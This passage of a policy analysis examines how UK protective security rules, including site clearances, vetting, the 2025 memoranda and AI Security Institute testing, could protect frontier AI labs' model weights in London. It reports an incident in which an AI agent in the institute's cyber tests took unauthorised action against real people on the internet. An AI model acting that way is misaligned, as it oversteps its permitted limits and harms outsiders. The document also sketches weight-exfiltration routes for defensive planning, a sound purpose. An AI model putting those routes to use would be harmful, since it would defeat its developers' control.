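# Applying UK protective security rules to frontier AI labs in London

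## The labs, the assets and the UK bodies that protect secrets

Protective security is the British government's name for the measures that guard sensitive information, people and buildings against spying, theft and sabotage. A private company that takes on secret work for the state must follow the government's protective security rules. Officials approve the company's site, check the backgrounds of the staff who will handle the material, and return to inspect. Defence contractors have worked under these rules for decades. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, developed as ordinary commercial businesses, but a foreign intelligence service might well value what they hold as highly as weapon designs.

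Three of these labs have research staff in London. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, have offices. All three have American parent companies. There is no public record of any of them holding a UK security clearance for its London site, but this is only weak evidence that they don't, because companies keep their clearances confidential.

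### Three labs around King's Cross

Google DeepMind is the oldest of the three and by far the largest in London. It started in the UK in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, Google's other big AI research group, in April 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns it through DeepMind Holdings Limited, and it had about 6,000 staff worldwide in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*. Its best-known products are Gemini, Google's main family of models, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

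It is harder to say how many of those people work in London. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union, which wants recognition at the lab, counted over 1,000 workers in the lab's London offices (*Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*). Fortune (2026) gave around 1,000 as the number whom recognition would cover. A union's bargaining unit can leave out managers, so the full figure may be higher, and a forecast by FutureSearch uses a range of 1,000 to 2,000. According to the same forecast, DeepMind's accounts for 2019 to 2024 give no headcount because other Alphabet companies employ the staff and charge DeepMind for them (£1.01bn in 2024). If that is right, DeepMind is not the legal employer of the people who would need vetting.

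The union campaign also has some bearing on security, because UK site clearance begins with a classified contract, often with the Ministry of Defence. The campaign grew out of anger at Google's decision in 2025 to drop its commitments not to use the lab's work for weapons and surveillance.

Control of Google DeepMind's models has been moving from London to California. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had led the lab from London, stepped down as chief executive and became chairman, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View, California, within the previous year, and oversight of Gemini moved as well, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google moved its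 AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. Whoever decides how to guard Gemini is therefore probably now in California. Google still invests in London, where it opened a new UK headquarters, Platform 37, at King's Cross in summer 2026, as the newsletter uk20 described in *The new Square Mile*.

OpenAI opened its London office in 2023, its first outside the US. By July 2025 it had more than 100 staff there, and OpenAI (2025) said that the researchers and engineers among them contributed to its frontier models. By April 2026 it had about 200. Around 30 of those were researchers, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026), and the rest worked in engineering, customer support, policy, sales and similar jobs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*, the London teams' projects include the coding agent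 Codex and future models. OpenAI has leased 88,500 square feet at King's Cross, with room for 544 people, and expects to move in during 2027. RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* reports that the company wants London to become its largest research hub outside the US.

OpenAI's British subsidiary does research and charges the parent company for it. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, puts the cost of that research at £117.8m for the year. Under such arrangements the parent usually owns the results, but the published figures do not show who owns them here. The group is privately held, and Microsoft is one of its investors. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public that year.

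Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a little over 200 people in London in April 2026, including around 60 AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). OpenAI had a similar number of staff there but a smaller research group. Anthropic's new office has space for 800 people and is in the Knowledge Quarter, the cluster of research institutions around King's Cross, according to Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion*. Anthropic's investors include Amazon and Google, as City AM's *Anthropic* notes, so Google's parent, Alphabet, owns one of the three labs outright and has invested in another. Anthropic's shareholders may soon change, because it told bankers that it planned to raise $69.3bn by selling shares to the public. It withdrew the pricing details in November 2026 because some of the figures were wrong,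 as Koopman (2026) reported in *Anthropic retracts $69bn IPO plans after sending inaccurate figures to banks*.

Together, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 400 people in London in spring 2026 and have taken office space for 1,344. AI firms overall signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, up from 211,000 in all of 2025, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). Any security plan based on the two labs' current staff will be out of date before their new offices are ready.

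### What a thief would take

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training starts with random values and adjusts them over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model gives good answers. The finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for, and anyone who copies them can run the model with suitable chips and fairly ordinary software. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

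A theft would also remove the lab's controls. Customers normally reach a model over the internet through the lab's servers, so the lab can refuse or record their requests and close their accounts. A thief with the weights could run the model on private machines, retrain it at modest cost to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and keep it indefinitely.

Weights lose value as better models replace them. The know-how behind them probably lasts longer. It includes which data to use and in what order, which design changes worked, and which expensive experiments failed. Much of this fits on a few pages or in one person's memory, and researchers often lawfully take it with them when they change employers. In 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, as Nolan reported. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one well-placed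 researcher might learn more than it would from a stolen file.

Unreleased results are valuable for a similar reason. They show what the next model will be able to do and which lines of research work, so a rival does not have to find out for itself. Labs may also hold customer data. OpenAI names NatWest, Virgin Atlantic and Oxford University among its British users, and several tools in Humphrey, the civil service's AI assistant, use its technology. The contract and the technical set-up determine how much of these users' material reaches OpenAI's own systems. Any prompts and uploaded documents that do could interest a state that had no use for the model.

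States have clear motives for stealing these assets. Stealing a model saves the cost of training one. A capable model can help with hacking, intelligence analysis and weapons research, and a government with a copy of a model its adversaries rely on can search it for weaknesses. The Ministry of Defence warns contractors in its guidance *Industry Security Assurance Centre* that the UK is a "high priority espionage target" and that other countries seek British information "to advance their own military, technological, political and economic programmes". The warning does not mention AI, but frontier models would be useful to all four kinds of programme.

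### Who advises, who accredits and who tests

The UK system starts from a marking on a piece of information. The government uses three, OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and chooses between them by the harm that a leak would do and the skill of the likely attacker. Most government business is OFFICIAL, including delicate material that carries the extra label OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. (Model weights have a separate scale, SL1 to SL5, from the American research institute RAND, which ranks security by the attackers it could withstand.)

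A company that has to keep SECRET material on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance (FSC). It appears as List X in older documents, and many people in the industry still use that name. The clearance covers one site rather than the whole company, and approval involves checks on the building, the people and, where the owners are foreign, the board. A contracting authority, usually the government department whose classified contract creates the need, has to sponsor the clearance.

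The Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC), a team in the Ministry of Defence, assesses and inspects these sites for defence contracts. It also handles Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA), an approval of how a company manages its vetted staff. ISAC advises contractors too, but it is the only body described here that grants accreditation. Some other departments can award FSC status for their own contracts.

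In national security vetting, the government checks a person's background, to a depth that depends on the job, and grants a clearance: the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) or, for regular access to the most sensitive material, Developed Vetting (DV). People, like sites, cannot apply for themselves and need a sponsor with a reason for the clearance.

Two other bodies give security advice. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, covers physical and personnel security, including doors, visitors, hiring and employees who turn against their employer. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, covers computers and networks and helps when a serious attack happens. A lab can use their published guidance without a government contract, but following all of it does not give the lab an FSC.

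The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and researches the risks they bring. It works with the labs by agreement and knows their models better than the other bodies do. But its test results don't show whether the building where a model's developers work is secure, and it doesn't issue security clearances.

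### Secrets that no government owns

The whole accreditation system is designed for secrets that belong to the government. A department marks information and shares it with a contractor on conditions. In defence work, those conditions come in a security aspects letter, which specifies which parts of the job are classified. The Ministry of Defence describes this letter as the legal instrument under which a contractor may face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act. To get an FSC, a company needs a contract at SECRET or above and a reason to do the work or hold the material on its own premises. A company without such a contract has no sponsor and so cannot get the clearance.

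A company makes model weights with its own money and owns them much as it owns its source code. No government has classified them. A lab that wanted to put its London office under the full protective security regime only to keep its own model safe would have nobody to sponsor it.

A lab might win a classified contract for other work and get a clearance through that, but this would protect its model weights less than one might expect. Suppose a department hired DeepMind to analyse SECRET sonar recordings in a locked room at King's Cross. The inspectors would look hard at the room, the machines in it and the people with keys. Gemini's weights, which staff might be able to reach from ordinary desks upstairs, would fall outside the contract. The weights would still benefit somewhat, since good guards and an alert security officer protect whatever is in the building, but the lab would largely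 decide how far the added protection extended.

The National Security Act 2023 gives private secrets some protection by making it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power. A frontier lab's weights would very likely count as a trade secret. However, the offence applies to whoever takes or discloses the secret and does not require the owner to protect it, and a conviction in London would not stop a copy already running abroad.

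The mismatch is practical as well as legal. A contractor can usually keep SECRET material in a known place, with a short list of people who need to see it. Model weights are working tools that researchers probe and modify and engineers copy between data centres, and the public queries released models all day. Rules that suit drawings in a safe would stop much of that work if a lab applied them to every copy of the weights.

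The government could create a classified interest, for instance by commissioning a version of a model trained on SECRET data. It could then presumably mark the resulting weights, sponsor the site that held them and vet the people who used them. The original commercial model would have nearly all the same abilities, but it would still be the lab's private property and would not be covered by the protective security system.

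## What the 2025 memoranda and the AI Security Institute already provide

In 2025 the British government signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three labs. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do together and is usually not binding. These three are the closest thing on the public record to a security agreement between the labs and the British state. They cover public services, science, infrastructure and research with the AI Security Institute (AISI), but contain no terms for clearing a site, vetting staff or guarding model weights.

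### The three memoranda compared

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the British party to all three memoranda. It ran AI policy until the prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished it in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed the first, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December.

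| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access for AISI | No specific commitment | No specific commitment | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
| Information exchange | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | Possible new programme for sharing technical information | Closer exchange on capabilities, signs of faster AI progress and new security risks |
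| Supply chain | A topic to explore | Nothing | Nothing |
| Defence | Nothing | Possible projects in "defence and security" | Nothing on defence; joint work on national cyber resilience |
| Duration | None stated | None stated | 36 months |
| Legal force | Voluntary, non-binding | Voluntary, non-binding | Voluntary, non-binding |

The Anthropic memorandum is mostly about helping people find government information and services online. It mentions the supply chain once, in a list of topics the two sides might explore, where it refers to securing "the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure". The AI supply chain ordinarily means chips, data centres and electricity. One could stretch the phrase to cover protecting finished models, but nothing else in the text supports that reading.

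Of the three memoranda, only OpenAI's mentions defence. It lists "justice, defence and security, and education technology" as areas where joint projects might develop "sovereign solutions" to British problems. For site clearance, this may be the most useful phrase in any of the memoranda, because companies usually get a sponsor through a defence project at SECRET, but such a project is still only a possibility. The memorandum also raises the idea of OpenAI joining AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has chosen for new data centres, and of strengthening Britain's ability to train and run next-generation models. If OpenAI did either, valuable weights would probably be held in British data centres, and OpenAI and DSIT have published nothing about who would set the security rules there.

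The DeepMind memorandum is the most specific and seems to have had more input from lawyers. Besides access for AISI, it gives British scientists priority use of research tools such as AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, and says Google will explore a version of Gemini for government departments. The government's counterpart is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Demis Hassabis signed as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis has since left that job and authority over Gemini has moved to California, so the company named in the memorandum now also makes the decisions. A site clearance, however, would need a company that is responsible for the building in London.

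DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months from the last signature, until about December 2028. It also rules out any advantage or disadvantage for Google in bidding for government work, and creates no financial commitments. The department evidently did not want the memorandum mistaken for a contract. Anyone seeking a clearance would need a separate procurement as the basis for it.

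All three memoranda leave room for other, binding agreements. The labs probably signed confidentiality terms before letting officials test unreleased models, but any such terms are private. The only published rule on handling shared material, in the DeepMind memorandum, requires compliance with data protection law. That law protects people whose details appear in the data, but it would not protect a training method or test result that contained no personal data.

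### What AISI sees and how it guards it

The government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) explained that "Safety" became "Security" in February 2025 to reflect the institute's focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Ministers also cited its tests of Anthropic's new Mythos model in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), published in April 2026. The tests had shown that the model was substantially more capable at cyber offence, which the letter gave as a reason for companies to improve their defences.

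The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more access to models than a customer does. According to its *Incident Report* (August 2026), its testers work in "deliberately permissive conditions", with some of a model's safety filters switched off and the open internet available. Google DeepMind has let AISI test its most capable models since the institute opened. Under the research partnership that began with the December memorandum, the company also shares "proprietary models, data and ideas" (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*), of which the ideas may be the most sensitive. The joint research includes ways to monitor the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

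None of the memoranda gives AISI a copy of the weights. Testers can do a great deal through a connection to the lab's own servers. If AISI mostly works this way, a spy inside the institute could learn what a model can do and how to get round its safeguards, but could not simply copy it. The public documents do not settle whether AISI does work this way, because "priority technical access" could mean early use of a finished model or something much deeper.

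AISI has had a serious security failure of its own. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The cause was a cyber test that AISI had run 122 times on several models. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

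The published account does not describe any theft of a lab's secrets. But if an agent can reach strangers on the internet from a system, data can leave that system too, and any lab deciding what to share with AISI would want to know that. By 1 October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AISI had restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It described these changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) and said that it could resume most of its testing. The changes are mainly meant to contain agents. They would also make it harder to smuggle material out, but AISI has not described in comparable detail how it stores what the labs give it or who can access it.

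AISI also does not appear to publish which clearances its staff hold. As civil servants, they go through the standard checks on identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record, which are less thorough than national security vetting. Those who work with classified intelligence on weapons or hacking presumably hold at least a Security Check. Even if all of them did, their clearances would not cover anyone at the labs.

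### Testing a model and accrediting a site

AISI's close testing of a lab's models does little to prepare the lab for accreditation, because the two processes have very little in common. Testers give a model difficult or dangerous tasks and record what it does, while inspectors look at the locks, the computer network, the visitor log, the list of people with access and the directors' other interests. A model could refuse every dangerous request that AISI tried and still be on a server that a disgruntled engineer could copy overnight. A lab could also store a very dangerous model securely.

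The results also go out of date in different ways. A test, which can be done without visiting the lab, applies to one version of a model, and the lab may replace that version within months. An inspection covers a building and working arrangements, so it needs repeating when the company moves offices or changes hands.

Testing gives officials a reason to care about security because it shows how much harm a stolen model could do. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies lack security "that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models". His opinion carries some weight because he worked closely with the labs' models, but it is not the finding of an inspection, and AISI has no power to carry one out.

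AISI is not asking for such a power either. In October it began work on good practice for developers, after Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes this work as a contribution to an industry-wide effort that could later inform formal standards, and says that AISI "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

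### How Washington interrupted the testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the labs' goodwill. In September 2026 it became clear that AISI also depends on the American government's goodwill.

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which the UK and US signed at Chequers on 18 September 2025, covers AI along with nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, it includes joint research programmes between science agencies, support for exports of chips, data centres and models, and collaboration on secure AI infrastructure. It also provides for a partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work on methods of measurement, understand the most advanced models and exchange staff. A separate passage on research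 security provides for the two countries to share ways to spot and reduce threats to research in both industry and universities. The memorandum does not provide for recognising each other's site clearances or guarantee British access to American models. It is also non-binding, and takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement.

By summer 2026 the US government was paying more attention to who could access new models, and when. Earlier that year it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In August the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

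Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. On 9 September, Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic announced that only some US organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad.

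On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, had asked both companies not to give new models to the AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and added, "Because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts the September launches as the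 second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

Most accounts, including the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), describe a request, but Butcher calls it an order. The difference matters legally because a company may refuse a request, but it seems to have mattered little here. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, and its memorandum with Britain gave AISI no right to object.

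Within three weeks, on 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) and Butcher both relied on that report. According to Butcher, the change followed private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether DeepMind had ever stopped sharing. This matters because DeepMind is the only lab whose memorandum offers AISI priority access, and its conduct that month would show how far AISI can rely on that offer under American pressure.

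On 12 October the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It did not name the models. Those launched on 22 September were already public, so the announcement shows that testing had resumed but not that AISI was again seeing models before release. The only evidence of renewed pre-release access is The Telegraph's report.

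AISI may have lost little in practice, since it had suspended its own riskiest cyber tests for much of the same period. The episode is more worrying for anyone planning a deeper arrangement. A request from Washington was enough to stop a few British officials from trying out a model, and letting British inspectors set conditions on how an American company stores that model would be a much bigger concession.

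### Who holds the memoranda now

DSIT, the department that negotiated the memoranda, no longer exists. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet from 22 July, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office together with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reports that in September ministers placed AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. This new body combines Number 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office, so both descriptions probably refer to the same place. A letter from Narayan (2026) to a parliamentary committee on 23 September carries the Cabinet Office's address. AISI's website still describes it as a directorate of DSIT.

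No public document shows who inherited the memoranda. Their contents have probably been split between departments. AISI's research and access would have gone with it to the Cabinet Office. AI investment and infrastructure, presumably including OpenAI's interest in Growth Zones, went to the business department, and cyber security policy went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), the government told MPs in September that it had not yet settled which departments would take a few policy areas, and that it expected to finish the transfers by the end of the month.

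The memoranda are not binding, so no legal rights are at stake. But a lab that wanted to add security terms to its memorandum would first have to find out whom to ask, and that might differ from paragraph to paragraph.

### Could AISI or its department sponsor a clearance?

AISI could probably not act as the contracting authority for a Facility Security Clearance (FSC), because it is part of a department and the department signs. The British party to the DeepMind memorandum was the Secretary of State acting on behalf of the Crown, and AISI appears only as the body that would receive access. A classified contract for AISI's benefit would presumably take the same form, with the Cabinet Office as the contracting authority and AISI as the customer inside it.

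No published source rules this out or shows that the Cabinet Office has done it for an AI lab. It is unclear whether the Cabinet Office would award FSC status itself or leave that to another department. Conveniently, the July reorganisation will place AISI and the vetting service close together administratively, because security vetting is moving to a new OneGov Delivery Agency within the Cabinet Office's group of organisations.

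The harder problem is finding secret work that has to happen at the lab. AISI's tests could supply some. Detailed evidence that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, or break into a particular British network, might well deserve a SECRET marking. The developers would need to see it to fix the model, and if they had to study it on their own computers at King's Cross, they would need a cleared site. The government's cyber defence work could also qualify. The Cabinet Office says two pilots with frontier AI have already helped find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and a list of those not yet fixed would be valuable to any hostile state.

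In either case, officials could more cheaply vet a handful of the lab's engineers and invite them to work in a government building that already has secure rooms. The lab would then have cleared staff, but its own offices would remain uncleared and no safer than before. Clearing the lab's site would be slower and more expensive, so a department would need a good reason to do it.

Sponsorship would also change AISI's relationship with the labs. At present it asks for access and offers expertise in return. If its own department sponsored a clearance, the department would set security conditions for companies whose voluntary cooperation AISI needs for its other work, and could withdraw its approval from them. AISI would also be testing the products of a company from which its department was buying. The DeepMind memorandum already covers this risk, as neither side intends to do anything under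 it that could create a conflict of interest in later procurements. A department with its own need for classified AI work, most obviously the Ministry of Defence, would be a more natural sponsor and would leave AISI free to continue testing.

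## Finding out which weights and computers are in London

Assessors for any department that sponsored a clearance would need to know what the London site held. Outsiders can find out only part of this for model weights. Amazon almost certainly keeps copies of several Claude models in London data centres, where Anthropic's staff cannot access them. Much less is public about Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's weights, and none of the three labs publishes a full list of where it keeps its models.

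### Taking the inventory

An assessor could begin with storage. A lab keeps many copies of a model besides the finished one, including training snapshots, backups, compressed versions that need less computing power, and versions that researchers have retrained for experiments. Most of these would be useful to a thief. The lab should have a register that gives each copy's location, owner and deletion date. The assessor would compare the register with what is on the storage systems, since people make copies for quick tests and forget about them.

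The next step is to find out where the models run. To run a model, a computer has to load the weights from storage into its chips' memory, and a large model needs many chips working together. Every data centre that runs a model therefore has a copy of its weights, and popular models run in several data centres at once.

The assessor would then ask who can read the weights. Far fewer people should be able to open the files that contain a model than can send it questions. Researchers often run their own code on the machines that hold the model, and that code could copy the weights unless the lab prevents it. The assessor would also include system administrators and the cloud company's engineers. RAND (2024) recommended that labs move all copies of their weights to a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access, and found that labs had not yet fully done so.

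Finally, the assessor would take one researcher's laptop in London and list every system it can sign in to, then every system those can reach, continuing until they either reached the weights or found no further systems. The researcher could also try to copy a harmless file as large as a model onto the laptop, to test whether anything blocked the transfer and how soon somebody called to ask about it.

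### The copies of Claude in Amazon's data centres

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through cloud companies. One of these is Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service runs models from many developers. AWS's *Regional availability by models* sets out three ways to handle a customer's request. AWS can process it entirely within one region, which is a group of data centres around a city, or send it anywhere in a wider area such as the EU, or send it anywhere in the world. For customers who connect through London, AWS offers these options:

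| Model | Wholly in London | Within the EU area | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | No | No | Yes |

AWS's London region must have copies of the four Claude models in the first row, because chips cannot run a model without its weights. London may also have copies of the models in the other rows, but the evidence is weaker. AWS may send a worldwide request to any region that supports the model, possibly including London.

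AWS controls the copies, according to its *Data protection*. In each region, it runs a separate account for each developer's models, copies the developer's software into that account and gives the developer no access to the account. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, which covers a newer way of connecting to the service, likewise states that Anthropic's personnel have no access to the machines that run the models.

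If the government accredited Anthropic's office at King's Cross and vetted everyone in it, Amazon's London copy of Claude Opus 5.5 would be no safer, because the relevant buildings and engineers are Amazon's. Google and Microsoft may have British copies too, since Anthropic offers European customers country-specific processing through both companies' clouds (*Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*).

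Customers can check some of this themselves. AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes an organisation with American headquarters that needed Claude to process its requests only in London. AWS set up permissions that blocked requests to any other region. It then recommended searching the activity logs in every region, where all the requests should appear in London's log and none in the others. A government department could use this test to confirm where its own prompts went, but it wouldn't learn how many copies of the weights Amazon keeps or which employees can read them.

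Any inventory would also need frequent updates, because AWS adds and retires models. In that August 2026 guide, AWS named only Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as Claude models that customers could confine to London, and it has since added two more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became available in London in June 2025, according to AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock in London* (2025), and AWS set its retirement there for 30 July 2026. An assessor would want proof that AWS had deleted the weights after that date, because a retired model can still be useful to a thief.

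### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's computers

As far as outsiders can tell, the labs do most of their large-scale training in the United States. OpenAI's sites include one in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses an Amazon complex in Indiana. Google trains Gemini on its own chips across several data centres.

DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 indicates that the British company is very unlikely to train frontier models on its own computers. At the end of that year, its tangible assets, such as equipment and furniture, had a book value of £176,000, which is probably less than the price of one new high-end AI server. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating that year, an average of about 845 kilowatts. A data centre planned for Loughton in Essex was to have 23,040 AI chips and 50 megawatts of power, or roughly 2.2 kilowatts per chip.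 At that rate, DeepMind's energy use would run fewer than 400 chips, even if none of it went to heating and lighting the offices.

But these figures cover only one of Alphabet's many companies. According to the accounts, other Alphabet companies directly employ DeepMind's workforce, and they may well own its computers too. DeepMind's accounts would not include any computers those companies have in Britain.

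Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of London, in September 2025, and it sells cloud computing from a London region. Windows Central's *Sam Altman announces Stargate UK* mentions that Google has committed to building new AI data centres in the UK. An assessor would have to ask Google which versions of Gemini are at these sites.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's best models are in Britain. Amazon's table gives no evidence of a London copy of GPT-6, but Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models and has data centres in the UK. AWS runs two other OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, entirely in London. An assessor could leave both off the list of secrets because OpenAI has published their weights.

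### Britain's delayed AI data centres

OpenAI had planned to run its models on dedicated machines in Britain. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with the chip designer Nvidia and the data centre company Nscale. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) presented the partnership as a way to serve "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters". A government department with sensitive work would be an obvious customer. Nscale said that OpenAI would explore taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and that the number could later rise to 31,000. According to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, the plan included sites in the AI Growth Zone around North Tyneside and Blyth, in north-east England.

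OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), it said it would go ahead once conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. It gave no date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project, so the plans may not have been far advanced.

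The Loughton data centre was a separate Nscale project, with Microsoft as the customer. Nscale expected the chips in early 2027 and said the site would be the UK's largest AI supercomputer once it went live. Microsoft confirmed on 19 October 2026 that it had pulled out, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Nscale says it remains committed to the site, but grid power has been delayed until the 2030s, according to Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (2026).

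Either project might have given the government a chance to agree security terms before the weights arrived. Without either project, frontier weights in Britain will probably be stored mainly in ordinary commercial cloud data centres for the next few years.

### What an accreditor could inspect

An FSC covers only one site, so clearing an office in London does not clear a data centre in Texas or Indiana that holds the weights. How much an FSC inspection could achieve depends on how London staff use the model, and there are three main possibilities.

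The simplest case for an inspector is a copy of the weights stored in the London office. The inspector could see the room, the servers and the locks, check who has keys, trace every cable that leaves and ask what happens to old disks. Inspectors already do similar work for SECRET drawings. But the lab would still have its other copies in the United States, and a thief could target whichever copy had the weakest protection. An office is also a poor place to run a frontier model, which needs a lot of power and cooling, so a lab would be more likely to keep small research models there than its best ones.

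More often, staff in London probably use weights that stay in an American data centre. The inspector could examine the laptops, the office network and how staff prove their identity when they sign in, but could not examine anything on the American side, including the servers, the permissions and the logs of who did what. The parent company could share its records, but a British inspector would largely have to trust them.

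An office inspection would miss a further weakness in this arrangement. An intruder who took over a researcher's laptop at King's Cross and used it to control a machine in Texas could make that machine send the weights straight to a server in a third country. Only a few typed commands would cross the London network, so even a perfect monitor on the office's internet connection would record nothing unusual.

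The third possibility is a model that runs in a British data centre, as some Claude models already do. An inspector could visit the building, look at the machines and check the staff who maintain them. The owner, however, would usually be a cloud company, which would need its own clearance and its own reason for having one. Its engineers abroad might be able to administer the machines remotely, and other customers would be using the same buildings. A department could ask for a separate, locked area with locally based staff, at considerable extra cost. (Data centres also count as critical national infrastructure in Britain, but this is a different status from an FSC.)

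A lab could easily be in all three situations at once, with small models on office machines, its newest model in America and last year's in a London data centre. The clearance would have to specify which of these it covered.

### How quickly the weights could leave

Weights are large files, so a slow connection can help protect them. The time needed to send them is the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the bytes per parameter times eight, divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

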